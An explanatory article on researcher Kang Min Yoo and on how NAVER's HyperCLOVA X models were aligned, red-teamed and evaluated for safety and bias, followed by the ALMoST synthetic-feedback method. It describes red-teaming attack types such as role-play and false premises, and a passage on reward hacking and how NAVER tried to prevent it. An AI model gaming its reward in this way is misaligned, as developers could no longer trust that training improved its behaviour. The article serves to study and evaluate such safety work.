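# Kang Min Yoo and the safety work on NAVER's HyperCLOVA X

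## Kang Min Yoo's path from data augmentation to HyperCLOVA X

Kang Min Yoo (유강민, also written Yoo Kang-min) is a South Korean researcher in natural language processing. He joined NAVER, the company behind South Korea's largest search engine, in 2020, and later led the Foundation Research team at its subsidiary NAVER Cloud. The team does research for HyperCLOVA X, NAVER's family of large language models with a focus on Korean. Yoo is the first-named author of the 2024 technical report on those models. Much of his own research concerns the shortage of good training data and ways to have language models generate some of it.

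Pretraining is one of several stages in building a model like HyperCLOVA X. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. One model in the family was pretrained on roughly six trillion tokens, mostly Korean and English, according to its technical report, *HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025). A pretrained model can do some tasks from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this in-context learning.

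Such a model still tends to continue a user's text instead of carrying out the request. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further on example requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In red teaming, people try to get the model to give harmful answers so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses.

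### A doctorate on invented data

Yoo took his doctorate in computer science, with a dissertation on data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered or invented examples. In NAVER's interview *Technology that opens a new world* (2024), he described the aim as finding better ways to create data with AI models and learning how such data helps a model improve itself. The interview omits the university and the title of the thesis. The university appears to have been Seoul National University, because Sang-goo Lee, a professor there, is the last author of nearly every pre-2020 paper listed in *Kang Min Yoo*, his entry in dblp, a standard computer science bibliography.

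Software that books restaurant tables by voice learns from sentences in which someone has marked the purpose (a booking) and the details (seven o'clock, four guests). Marking them by hand is slow and expensive. In *Data Augmentation for Spoken Language Understanding via Joint Variational Generation* (2019), Yoo, Youhyun Shin and Lee trained a model to write such sentences with the markings already in place. They used a variational autoencoder, which compresses each training example into a short list of numbers, adds some randomness, and learns to rebuild the example from the result. The trained model can then turn new lists of numbers into new examples. Language-understanding systems performed better when trained on both the synthetic and the real sentences.

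Yoo, Lee and colleagues moved from single sentences to whole conversations in *Variational Hierarchical Dialog Autoencoder for Dialog State Tracking Data Augmentation* (2020). The difficulty is keeping a generated conversation coherent. For example, a customer who asks for a cheap hotel in the first turn should not want an expensive one in the fourth unless the conversation gives a reason. Their model therefore generated the speaker, the speaker's goal, the purpose of each utterance and its wording at linked levels. Adding the generated conversations to the training data made programs that track what a customer wants more robust.

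Yoo joined NAVER's AI Lab in July 2020, when, by his account, the company needed data augmentation techniques. He also worked for the Conversation team, which handled machine learning for chatbots, because he wanted his research to be used in actual services.

### HyperCLOVA, 2020–2021

OpenAI had just presented GPT-3, whose 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights) made in-context learning work across many tasks, though almost entirely in English. Yoo recalled that his team began work on HyperCLOVA, a NAVER model of comparable scale, in September 2020. *HyperCLOVA X*, an article about NAVER Cloud on the European Commission's Futurium platform, also dates the company's heavy investment to that autumn.

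Boseop Kim and colleagues described the result in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021). Their largest model had 82 billion parameters and trained on about 560 billion tokens, most of them Korean, from sources such as NAVER's blogs, discussion forums, news and question-and-answer service. GPT-3's training text was less than 0.02% Korean. Korean attaches particles to nouns and endings to verbs, so splitting text into tokens by string frequency alone can break words in awkward places. HyperCLOVA's tokenizer therefore first divides words into morphemes, the smallest units with meaning, and then applies the usual frequency-based method within them.

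HyperCLOVA achieved the best results to date on several Korean tasks with few or no examples in the prompt, and larger versions of the model generally performed better. The team raised scores further with p-tuning, which learns numbers that serve as part of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. They also built HyperCLOVA Studio, an interface where people without machine-learning training could make prototypes by writing prompts. In one trial of Studio, similar to Yoo's earlier work on data augmentation, the model was given the name of a customer's intention, such as booking for one person, and wrote sentences that a customer might use.

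It is hard to tell how much of this was Yoo's work. He is 21st of the 37 authors on dblp, and the order does not show who did what. By his own account in the interview, he was in the project from its beginning, but he speaks there mostly of "our team".

### How GPT3Mix makes training examples

In April 2021, five months before the HyperCLOVA paper, Yoo and four colleagues, including Dongju Park and Jaewook Kang, posted *GPT3Mix: Leveraging Large-scale Language Models for Text Augmentation*, which is much more clearly his work than the later paper. *GPT3Mix* kept the goal of his doctorate but changed the method. Instead of training a special generator for each task, it used a large pretrained model to write new examples from a prompt.

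Suppose a company wants a small program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and has only a few dozen labelled reviews. (The reviews and numbers below are invented for illustration.) GPT3Mix works as follows:

1. Pick a few real examples at random, say "Warm, funny and over too soon" (positive) and "Two hours I will never get back" (negative).
2. Put them in a prompt that explains the task: each item is a film review followed by its sentiment, which is either positive or negative. End the prompt where the next review should begin.
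3. Let the large model continue. It might write "Starts warmly, then forgets where it was going", a mixture of the two originals in tone and wording.
4. Read off the probability that the model gives to each label as the next word. If "negative" gets 0.24 and "positive" 0.06, divide both by their sum of 0.30. The new review is then 80% negative and 20% positive.
5. Repeat with other examples, and train the small classifier on the real and the synthetic reviews together.

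The fractional answer in step 4 is a soft label. It gives the small classifier more information than a plain "negative" would, because it includes the large model's uncertainty. For a new text *x* and a label *y*, the soft label is *p*(*y* | *x*) = *q*(*y*) / Σ *q*(*y*′), where *q* is the large model's probability for the word that stands for a label and the sum runs over all labels.

A small classifier costs less per query than having the large model classify each review directly, and it can learn from more examples than fit in a prompt. In the experiments, GPT3Mix clearly outperformed earlier augmentation methods on a range of classification tasks. Because GPT-3's pretraining data might have included the test reviews, the model could have been reproducing them. Yoo and his co-authors therefore assembled a new test set from film reviews that postdated the training data, and the benefit persisted.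 The small classifier can still inherit the large model's errors. If the large model misreads sarcasm, it will generate mislabelled sarcastic reviews, and the classifier will learn from them.

Yoo's later alignment research again used one model's judgement in place of human labels. One example is ALMoST, a method that trains models on synthetic comparisons between answers.

### Whether the labels in a prompt need to be right

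GPT3Mix relies on a model following the examples in its prompt. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues tested what models learn from such examples by replacing the correct labels with random ones. Performance barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. The examples seemed to help mainly by showing the format, the kind of text and the set of possible answers. If that held generally, a model could still classify sentiment well when half the reviews in its prompt were mislabeled.

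Yoo and colleagues answered with *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, at the EMNLP conference the same year. (Yoo is the first author of the conference version; the preprint of May 2022 puts Junyeob Kim first and Yoo seventh.) They ran tasks with different shares of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the scores:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × (share of correct labels)

The slope *b* is their label-correctness sensitivity. At a slope of 0.3, going from all wrong labels to all correct ones would add 30 percentage points. A slope near zero would support Min and colleagues' claim.

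Another measure, the ground-truth label effect ratio, shows how much of the benefit of having examples comes from their labels being correct. It divides the difference in score between correct and random labels by the difference between correct labels and no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with randomly labelled ones and 70% with correctly labelled ones, the ratio is (70 − 60) / (70 − 50), or one half.

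Correct labels mattered a good deal in some tasks and set-ups and little in others. Larger models and wordier prompt templates could make performance more resistant to wrong labels. So the earlier finding was real, but averaging over many tasks had hidden large differences between them. Random labels also corrupt the examples only partly, since about half of them are right by chance in a two-way task. Yoo's measure covers the whole range down to labels that are all wrong, so it is a better test of whether a model uses the pairing of text and label, though it does not establish how the model uses that pairing.

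Several of his other papers from these years are about getting more out of a model with limited resources. *Self-Generated In-Context Learning* (2022) had a model write its own examples for the prompt, and *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (2023) combined prompting with a simple classifier that can use more examples than fit in a prompt. *Self-Guided Contrastive Learning for BERT Sentence Representations* (2021) used signals from a model's inner layers to improve its numerical summaries of sentences. PEQA, a 2023 method by Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues including Yoo, saves a great deal of memory by fine-tuning only the scaling factors of a model whose weights are stored as small integers.

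### January 2023

None of this research had turned HyperCLOVA into an assistant. By the end of 2022, NAVER had nearly settled the basic structure of HyperCLOVA X, the model's successor. Yoo told NAVER's interviewer that the team had little sense at the time of how such models would help ordinary users. Academics had started to discuss the question, he said, but "we were rather ignorant of it".

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, changed his mind. It showed that a model could do a good job of following instructions in everyday language. Korean users flocked to it in December and January. Yoo feared that NAVER would be overwhelmed if it did not move quickly. Above all, he feared that ChatGPT would outperform HyperCLOVA X in Korean, where NAVER had the most reason to expect an advantage. In January 2023 he pressed his colleagues to build their own instruction-following model and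 persuaded the organisation to set up a task force. NAVER unveiled HyperCLOVA X and its chatbot CLOVA X in August, according to *Keeping curiosity alive*, its interview with one of Yoo's colleagues.

This recollection comes from a company profile a year later, after the bet had succeeded, so it may overstate the effect of one man's persuasion. But its candour about what the team had missed makes it more believable, and Yoo credits colleagues who kept going as resources ran short.

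Yoo said it would be of "tremendous value" if the model raised human productivity, or Korea's whole economy, by at least 1%. He didn't say how this would be measured or when it might happen. He also said, "I think NAVER equals Korea's AI competitiveness." NAVER's wider argument for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country builds and controls itself, relies on a similar link between the company and the country.

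By February 2024 the Foundation Research team was studying new techniques before the main model needed them. Yoo mentioned extending HyperCLOVA X to images, audio and video, and two ways for a model to use spare computing capacity to improve itself. One was rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model writes many answers, a check discards the bad ones, and the model trains on the rest. He called the other "Super-Distillation"; distillation means training one model on the output of another. To pass knowledge from larger models to smaller ones, the team was also borrowing from Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to rank learning from simple recall up to creative work. As in his thesis, each of these training methods has a model learn from material that a model produces.

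In the published text, Yoo discusses competition, usefulness and efficiency but does not mention safety, including harmful answers, misuse or red teaming. The technical report that appeared under his name less than two months later has a good deal on safety. The omission is weak evidence about his priorities because the text is an extract with a link to a fuller interview, the questions are about his career and motivation, and an editor chose what to keep. Yoo's interview was not among the staff profiles on NAVER's recruiting site in May 2026.

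### His post and most recent work

The latest dated evidence of Yoo's position is a press release from 30 June (NAVER, 2025), which names him as Leader of Foundation Research at NAVER Cloud, in charge of evaluating the performance of HyperCLOVA X THINK, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. In it, Yoo said the model did notably well on visual reasoning although NAVER had not designed it for that. The figures in *HyperCLOVA X THINK* give this claim some support. A version with a vision module and its own visual training answered 46.4% of 206 science and mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam, against 40.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 50.9% for its o1. With the reasoning mode off, the score fell to 21.7%.

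The model also uses Peri-LN, a technique from a 2025 paper by Jeonghoon Kim and colleagues, with Yoo as last author. Peri-LN rescales the inputs and outputs of each component of a network's layers to keep them from growing too large. When NAVER trained two otherwise identical models of eight billion parameters, the one with Peri-LN had fewer sudden jumps in its error and reached a training loss about 15% lower in the same time.

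As of November 2025, Yoo's latest paper on dblp was *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, posted that October, on how to score models that reason before answering. *Cross-lingual Collapse*, also from 2025, examines how a model's written reasoning can revert to its dominant training language when the question is in another language, which is a problem for a Korean product. His name seems to be missing from the contributors to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, the January 2026 report by NAVER Cloud's HyperCLOVA X team. Moving to another project or leaving the company would explain this equally well.

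## How HyperCLOVA X was aligned and tested for safety

NAVER Cloud's *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (April 2024) covers two models that are now old, the larger HCX-L and the smaller HCX-S. It explains step by step how the team turned hostile conversations into training data, and it reports how safe the models were afterwards.

The title page names only the HyperCLOVA X Team, though Yoo is the first-named author. NAVER's press release *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report Reaffirms its Superiority Over Global Models* (2024) introduces him as the leader responsible for the report and quotes him on the model's ability in languages other than Korean. The remarks on safety come from the company and from Nako Sung, who directed the project.

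The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* lists hundreds of contributors by role in its last pages. Yoo is listed as Research Lead and as one of about twenty technical writers. The Safety Lead is Hwaran Lee, who also co-authored KoBBQ, a test of social bias that NAVER used on the models. So Yoo led the research as a whole, but Lee probably ran the safety work.

### Training the models

The pretraining data was one third Korean, one third code and one third multilingual text, mostly English. The team dropped documents with a lot of hate speech or advertising and removed personal details such as the first part of email addresses.

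The examples for supervised fine-tuning used special markers to show where the user's and the assistant's turns began. If a user typed such a marker, the system treated it as ordinary text, so users could not pass off their own words as the assistant's. In longer conversations the model learned only from the assistant's turns.

For the next stage, the team made a reward model out of the fine-tuned model by adding an output that gives each answer a single number, *r*. It learned from pairs of answers to the same request, one of which people had preferred. Training minimised this loss:

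loss = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen answer. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70, so training would change the weights much more. The team trained on the comparisons only once, because the reward model began to overfit after that.

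An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusted the language model in small steps towards answers with higher scores. To keep it from drifting too far from the fine-tuned version, the team subtracted a penalty:

adjusted reward = *r* − 0.04 × log(*p*_new / *p*_SFT)

Here *p*_new is the probability that the model in training gives to its answer, and *p*_SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives to the same answer. The logarithm, averaged over many answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two models are. If the new model is a thousand times as likely as the fine-tuned model to write an answer, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.28. Such a change is worthwhile only if it adds more than that to the reward.

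A model trained this way may find answers that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking. NAVER had particular reason to worry about this because its comparisons came from several products with different criteria, and the scores were spread differently from one source to the next. The team therefore rescaled the rewards and capped extreme ones. It also saw answers grow longer during training, as other developers had, so it collected more human feedback on models that rambled and used instructions with limits on length and format to decide when to stop training. It also added a training term that makes repeated sequences less likely. The team reports that this term worked, but gives no figures for any of these measures.

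### Nine kinds of unwanted content

NAVER's AI Ethics Principles are five broad commitments: to develop human-centred AI, respect diversity, balance reasonable explainability with convenience, account for safety in the design of services, and protect privacy and data security. An annotator could not grade an answer with those. The team therefore wrote a separate set of HyperCLOVA X Ethics Principles, which rule out nine kinds of content:

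- hate and harassment, including sexual aggression
- stereotypes about individuals or social groups
- harmful content, such as advice on crime, cruelty, sexual material and anything that endangers children
- self-anthropomorphism, where the model poses as a person with feelings or relationships
- subjectivity, meaning biased opinions on politics, religion or conflicts between the sexes
- copyright infringement
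- private information
- misinformation
- medical, legal, financial or other specialised advice that could harm the user

The list is broad, and the team says they update it as they find new risks in use. Most of it concerns what a chatbot might say to an ordinary customer. It has no separate entry for weapons of mass destruction or for loss of control over an AI system. NAVER's later AI Safety Framework covers severe risks.

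### A red-teaming session

An annotator starts with a topic, such as illegal activities or social bias, and a type of attack. The types include role-play, questions with a false premise, and requests where being helpful conflicts with being harmless. The annotator then devises a scenario and sends the opening message to several HyperCLOVA X models at once.

Each answer gets an overall score from 0 to 7. Safety counts first, and the more helpful of two equally safe answers scores higher. If three models' answers score 6, 4 and 1, they yield three ranking pairs for the reward model: 6 over 4, 6 over 1, and 4 over 1. Since none of these answers earned full marks, the annotator also writes a better one, which becomes training data for supervised fine-tuning. NAVER asks annotators to give objective information within safe limits or suggest an alternative, rather than write a flat refusal.

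The conversation then continues from the most harmful answer, here the one that scored 1, for up to seven turns. In later turns, the models respond to a conversation in which the assistant has already gone wrong, so the data includes examples of how to recover, which ordinary chats would rarely contain.

The same person invents the attack, grades the answers and writes the replacement, so one person's blind spots can affect all three steps. NAVER required annotators and inspectors to pass a Korean comprehension test and taught them its principles, while respecting their personal views on safety. It does not report how many annotators there were, how often two of them agreed or how many conversations they produced. It acknowledges that the work can harm annotators' mental health, and it let them change roles or stop at any time.

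### What the human testers found

To test the finished models, NAVER's red teamers attacked HCX-S, HCX-L and OpenAI's GPT-4 with the same prompts and scored the answers from 0 (harmful) to 7 (safe). They held 339 conversations, averaging five turns each. HCX-S averaged 4.21, HCX-L 3.82 and GPT-4 4.23.

By this measure, the smaller model was about as safe as GPT-4 and the larger one was less safe. The gap of 0.39 between NAVER's two models is probably not due to chance. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so even if each conversation counts as one observation, the standard error of each average is about 1.6 / √339, or 0.09. The team does not explain the gap. Perhaps the larger model was better at following instructions, including ones it should have refused, but the tests cannot show whether this is the reason.

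The scores also depend on NAVER's idea of a safe answer, and the team does not say whether the graders knew which model had written what. In one of the two examples it published, a user says that the sight of someone spoils their appetite and suggests having lunch without that person. GPT-4 agreed and asked where to eat, and got a 1. HCX-L got a 6 for a long lecture on respect, the value of lunch with colleagues and the need to talk problems through. GPT-4's answer was a little unkind, but it is hard to see it as close to the most harmful answer possible. In the other example, all three models warned against an acid attack, yet GPT-4 got a 4 and HCX-L a 6. The examples are misleading about the overall results, because HCX-L came first in both but last in the full test.

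The team also tested the models on 305 attack conversations that it had kept out of training, which it had translated and revised from prompts published by the American AI company Anthropic. The attack success rate was 5.93% for HCX-S and 7.42% for HCX-L. There is no figure for GPT-4, so the test does not show whether these rates were good for their time. The percentages don't match whole numbers of conversations (18 out of 305 would be 5.90%, and 23 would be 7.54%), so the team may have counted turns or averaged several graders. With so few conversations, the difference between the models could easily be chance, although HCX-S again did better.

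The order is reversed on NAVER's general benchmarks, where HCX-L has the best "harmlessness" score of all the models, 67.32 against 62.08 for HCX-S. This score multiplies a model's result on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of popular misconceptions, by one minus its average toxicity when it completes text about social groups. For HCX-L that is 69.52 × (1 − 0.0317). Toxicity was below 0.06 for every model, so it barely affects the score. A high score therefore mostly means that a model avoids popular misconceptions, and it is weak evidence of how the model handles a request for help with a crime.

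### Toxicity in English and Korean

In the automatic toxicity tests, models completed the opening of a text, and Perspective API, a tool that rates toxicity, scored each completion from 0 to 1. In English, the team used 500 openings from a collection called RealToxicityPrompts. The models had similar scores, as the team concluded, but HCX-L was not the least toxic. SOLAR, a model with 10.7 billion parameters from the Korean company Upstage, averaged 0.0461, compared with 0.0547 for HCX-L. SOLAR produced one completion that scored above 0.5, and HCX-L produced two. The team nevertheless concluded that HCX-L was less toxic overall.

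The Korean test used 1,000 news and YouTube items, each with a headline and the first half of a comment. HCX-S and HCX-L had the two highest average toxicity scores of the seven models, 0.1631 and 0.1451. EEVE, another model adapted to Korean, averaged 0.1156. The authors argue that Perspective API works poorly in Korean and gives the same content a higher score than in English. They add that the models with lower toxicity scores ignored the context or wrote bad Korean, and conclude that their own models did best when output quality is also considered.

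The tool's weakness in Korean can explain why scores were higher than in English, but not by itself why NAVER's models scored higher than rivals whose Korean was graded by the same tool. Differences in quality are a more plausible explanation. SOLAR answered in Korean only 2.6% of the time, so its low average is based on about 26 completions. In one published example, a model called KORani was given a story about a politician leaving a debate and responded with a remark on same-sex marriage.

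But in the same example, HCX-S completed a comment by writing that the politician should have slapped the young people. That completion fits the context well, but it is also what a toxicity test is supposed to catch. It scored 0.42, below the 0.5 at which the team counted a completion as toxic. HCX-L condemned the comment instead of completing it, so it did not follow the instruction either. The team did not measure the quality of the Korean across the 1,000 items, and the two examples it chose are weak support for its conclusion.

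HCX-L looks better if one counts only completions scoring above 0.5. These made up 0.5% of its completions, compared with 0.8% for KORani and none for EEVE. The figure for HCX-S was 2.4%, which is hard to attribute to good grammar.

### Bias, and why guessing can look fair

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether a model relies on stereotypes. In an invented example, a text mentions an old man and a young man in a phone shop, and the model must say which of them needed help. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is "unknown". Another version of the text gives the answer, and the model only has to read it correctly.

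On 1,000 of these questions, HCX-L had the highest accuracy, 96.65%, when the text gave the answer. On ambiguous questions, SOLAR scored 91.67%, HCX-L 85.37% and HCX-S only 58.33%, though the team's summary reports HCX-L's score here in the same sentence as its "best" result. The ambiguous questions matter more for bias because, without evidence in the text, a model can rely only on its assumptions.

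KoBBQ adapts the test to South Korean society. NAVER used 1,000 items, tripled them and asked each in five wordings, for 15,000 prompts. HCX-L was the most accurate model both on questions where the text gave the answer (95.40%) and on ambiguous questions, where it did not (73.74%). Its accuracy on the ambiguous questions varied widely with the wording, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

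KoBBQ also measures diff-bias, which for ambiguous questions is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share that go against the stereotype. Lower scores are better. A model that understands no Korean and guesses among the three options will have a diff-bias close to zero, even though about a third of its answers are stereotyped. Falcon and KORani had almost exactly these results.

The table shows the results for ambiguous questions as percentages. The two middle columns follow from the accuracy and the diff-bias if every answer was one of the three options.

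| Model | "Unknown" (correct) | Stereotyped | Against the stereotype | Diff-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1 |
| KORani 13B | 33 | 34 | 33 | 1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 43 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| EEVE 10.8B | 27 | 47 | 26 | 22 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 41 | 41 | 18 | 23 |
| HCX-S | 40 | 45 | 15 | 30 |
| HCX-L | 74 | 23 | 3 | 20 |

HCX-L gave the fewest stereotyped answers, a strength that its diff-bias score doesn't show. But when it got an ambiguous question wrong, it chose the stereotype about seven times in eight, more often than any other model. A model that learns a lot about Korean society also learns its prejudices. HCX-S had the worst diff-bias of all. It is hard to call either of NAVER's models safer, because HCX-S did better under attack and HCX-L did better on bias.

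### The reports of 2025 and 2026

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* has much less on safety. One sentence lists filtered data, red teaming, refusal sampling and policy tuning. The team also used a language model to grade the fine-tuning examples that contained no reasoning, and removed those with low scores for helpfulness and safety. Some of the comparisons for the reward model came from NAVER's own judge models instead of people, a form of the synthetic feedback that Yoo has studied. The team raised the KL penalty in this stage from 0.04 to 0.1 for stability.

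The reward model scored only THINK's final answers because NAVER wanted the reasoning to develop freely. This avoids training the model to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable, but it also means that nothing in this stage discourages harmful material in the reasoning. The THINK report warns that the model may still produce toxic or biased text. Its evaluation covers Korean knowledge, mathematics, coding and translation but has no safety test, so readers can't tell whether THINK was safer than HCX-L. The report lists Yoo as a core contributor and has no separate contributor role for safety.

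*HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* refers to NAVER's ethics guidelines and names harmlessness as one aim of training on human preferences. It makes one concrete advance on privacy by using a language model to find personal information in the training text and rewrite those passages with generic substitutes, rather than only masking the information. NAVER reports that this cut the remaining personal information from 89.28% to 0.13%, but does not make clear what these are percentages of. The evaluation covers text, images and the use of software tools, but not safety. This omission matters more than it did for THINK, because this model can run commands and anyone can download its weights and retrain it. The report cites Yoo's work on scoring reasoning models, though he does not seem to be a contributor.

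*HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) presents a smaller model, also free to download, that takes in and produces text, images and sound. The paper's introduction lists tests of how well the model does this, including a study of which synthetic speech people prefer, but no safety tests. The model's speech component can copy the characteristics of a voice from a recording, which could help someone impersonate the speaker. NAVER's red teamers had no reason to test for this risk in 2024 because their conversations with the model were text-only.

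## Yoo's research on aligning models with less human feedback

NAVER relied on people to attack HyperCLOVA X, rank its answers and write better ones. A year earlier, Yoo had co-authored *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023), which describes a method that needs very little of this work. The researchers trained a model, ALMoST, on comparisons that came from a simple rule instead of human judges. Yoo is the sixth of seven authors, so the idea may not have been his, though it resembles GPT3Mix in using large models to produce training data for a smaller one.

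Human feedback is expensive. OpenAI used about 13,000 human demonstrations and 33,000 comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Some developers avoided the cost by training on the answers of OpenAI's models, but this made them dependent on another company's product and subject to its faults. Kim and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that this method copies the stronger model's style but not its knowledge.

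### One question through ALMoST

The rule is that a larger model, with more and better examples in its prompt, gives a better answer. The researchers applied it to LLaMA, Meta's family of downloadable models, in versions that had no alignment training. One of their questions asks what the assistant can say about the moon. (The lengths below are approximate, and the fifth answer is invented because the paper shows only four.)

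1. **Questions.** The researchers wrote ten questions by hand and had the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA generate about 10,000 more.
2. **Answers.** Five set-ups answer each question. A is the 30B model with three carefully written example conversations in its prompt. B is the same model with five ordinary examples, C the 13B model with three, D the 7B model with three, and E the 7B model with one. On the moon, A lists ten facts in 1,100 characters and B writes a paragraph of 590. C only asks, "What would you like to know?", which is about 30 characters. D gives a short factual answer of 210, and E, let us say, one of 70.
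3. **Ranking.** The rule puts A first, then B, C, D and E, which makes ten pairs. Nobody reads the answers.
4. **Filtering.** A first filter discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know". It keeps a pair only if the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one or longer than *M* − *S*/2, where *M* is the mean length of the five answers and *S* their standard deviation. Here both are about 400, so the threshold is about 200. C's answer is too short on both counts when paired with D or E, so those two pairs go and eight remain. A second filter keeps only the pairs where a reward model trained on answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange agrees with the ranking.
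5. **Reward model.** The surviving pairs from all the questions, 13,687 in total, train a new reward model with the same loss that NAVER later used for HyperCLOVA X.
6. **Fine-tuning.** Set-up A answers the moon question four more times, and the reward model picks the best answer. About 20,000 demonstrations made this way train a 7B model.
7. **Reinforcement learning.** The 7B model answers questions itself, and PPO trains it on the reward model's scores, with a KL penalty of 0.05.

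The researchers count only 18 human annotations, the ten questions and eight example conversations. That count excludes the 20,000 StackExchange pairs used for the second filter, which reflect the preferences of the site's users. ALMoST therefore needs little new human work but still relies on human judgement.

The moon example also shows an error that the rule can't catch. B's answer correctly calls the Moon the fifth-largest satellite in the Solar System, then calls it the second-largest in the next sentence. D's answer doesn't make this mistake, but the rule ranks B's higher, and the pair passes the length test. The paper does not report the StackExchange model's result for this pair.

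### How well ALMoST did

Kim and colleagues compared ALMoST with other open models of about the same size on two tests. In the first, a model chooses the more helpful, harmless or honest of two answers, so guessing gives 50%. The second is TruthfulQA, the test of misconceptions that NAVER also used. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Source of its training answers | Helpful | Harmless | Honest | TruthfulQA |
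|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly-v2 | People | 69.5 | 41.4 | 45.9 | 24.2 |
| Alpaca | InstructGPT | 71.2 | 53.4 | 62.3 | 19.5 |
| ALMoST, fine-tuned only | LLaMA | 79.7 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 31.5 |
| ALMoST, after PPO | LLaMA | 81.4 | 60.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT | 79.7 | 72.4 | 70.5 | 52.5 |

ALMoST was the most helpful of these models, but the evidence that it was safe is weak. The harmlessness percentages are consistent with a set of 58 questions, of which ALMoST got 35 right and Alpaca 31. Guessing would get 29 right on average. Vicuna, which learned from conversations with ChatGPT, got 42 right.

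The filter against "I don't know" could also train a model to give confident answers when it should express uncertainty. The honesty questions partly test for this, and ALMoST's score on them fell by about two questions out of 61 during reinforcement learning. That drop is small, so the concern is based more on the filter's design than on this result.

Human judges compared answers to 80 general questions on subjects such as time management. They preferred ALMoST to Alpaca on 55.0% of the questions and to Dolly-v2 on 58.8% (the paper's abstract gives 58.5%, but 47 out of 80 is 58.75%). ALMoST beat Vicuna on a quarter of the questions, tied on a quarter and lost on half. These results are weak evidence about safety, because the judges' on-screen instructions defined "helpful" and "honest" but not "harmless", and the published examples of the questions are innocuous.

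The team also tested the reward model on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons about helpfulness. It matched the human choice 65.2% of the time, as often as a reward model trained on 11,738 of Anthropic's comparisons. A reward model trained on all 43,835 matched it 71.8% of the time. Without the length and phrase filter, the synthetic reward model matched the human choice only 55.5% of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer (59.4%).

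Alignment made the model worse on other tests. On MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 31.3% for the original LLaMA to 28.9% after PPO, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. On LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage, it fell from 72.1% to 65.4%. The researchers acknowledge this decline and say their approach may be limited because it mostly trains for target values such as helpfulness.

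### When the larger model is worse

Kim and colleagues write that their assumptions are "often wrong" and attribute this to the randomness of generated text. Their own test suggests that the errors are partly systematic. GPT-4 compared each set-up's answers with Alpaca's on the 80 questions, judging each pair twice with the order reversed. The 30B model with five ordinary examples won 39 of the 160 comparisons, while the 7B model with three carefully written ones won 52, so the better prompt outweighed a more than fourfold difference in parameters.

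Larger models did win more often when the prompt stayed the same. With the careful examples, wins rose from 52 for the 7B model to 59 for the 13B and 77 for the 30B. The number of examples hardly mattered. The 7B model won 12 comparisons with either one or three ordinary examples, though the ranking always puts the three-example version (D) above the one-example version (E). The careful examples were also written to draw out longer answers, so some of their advantage may come from GPT-4 rating longer answers more highly.

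None of this tests whether larger models are less harmful. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence in *KoSBi*, a Korean dataset on social bias. They had four sizes of the original HyperCLOVA continue 450 texts about social groups and used an automatic classifier to judge whether the results were safe. The 82B model wrote a safe sentence on its first try 64.7% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the 6.9B model and about 71% for the 13B and 30B models. The three smaller models had extra training on spoken language, which may explain the difference. Still, always choosing the 82B model's answer would have meant relying on the least safe of the four. Similarly, HCX-L did worse than HCX-S in NAVER's red teaming.

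ALMoST's rule is therefore a reasonable way to judge helpfulness with little human feedback when prompts are comparable, but a poor basis for safety training. A capable model can give a fuller answer to a dangerous request, and both the rule and the length filter favour fuller answers. Only the example conversations, which are meant to elicit a harmless assistant, counter this preference in the ranking.

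### Synthetic feedback since 2023

A survey of alignment goals, *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023), describes ALMoST as reducing human preferences to a few heuristic rules. It also argues that feedback from models can avoid biases that people introduce. This is too generous to ALMoST, which retains the biases of StackExchange users and of whoever writes the example conversations.

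The broader idea has done well. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls data and feedback from models "a promising and scalable solution", and expects that models that surpass people in some field will need feedback people can't give. But the form has changed. ALMoST ranks answers by their source, whereas the judge models NAVER used for HyperCLOVA X THINK in 2025 assess the answers themselves. Yoo had moved in this direction by 2024 with *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (listed on dblp), in which, as the title indicates, a model judges its own answers.

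A judge model can detect that B contradicts itself about the moon, but it misses other kinds of errors. NAVER still used human preferences to train HyperCLOVA X 32B Think.

### Steering a model without retraining it

ALMoST changes a model's weights, whereas the method in *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) changes only how the model's next word is chosen at each step. Minbeom Kim did the work as an intern at NAVER AI Lab. The co-authors include Yoo and Hwaran Lee, who was later the Safety Lead for HyperCLOVA X.

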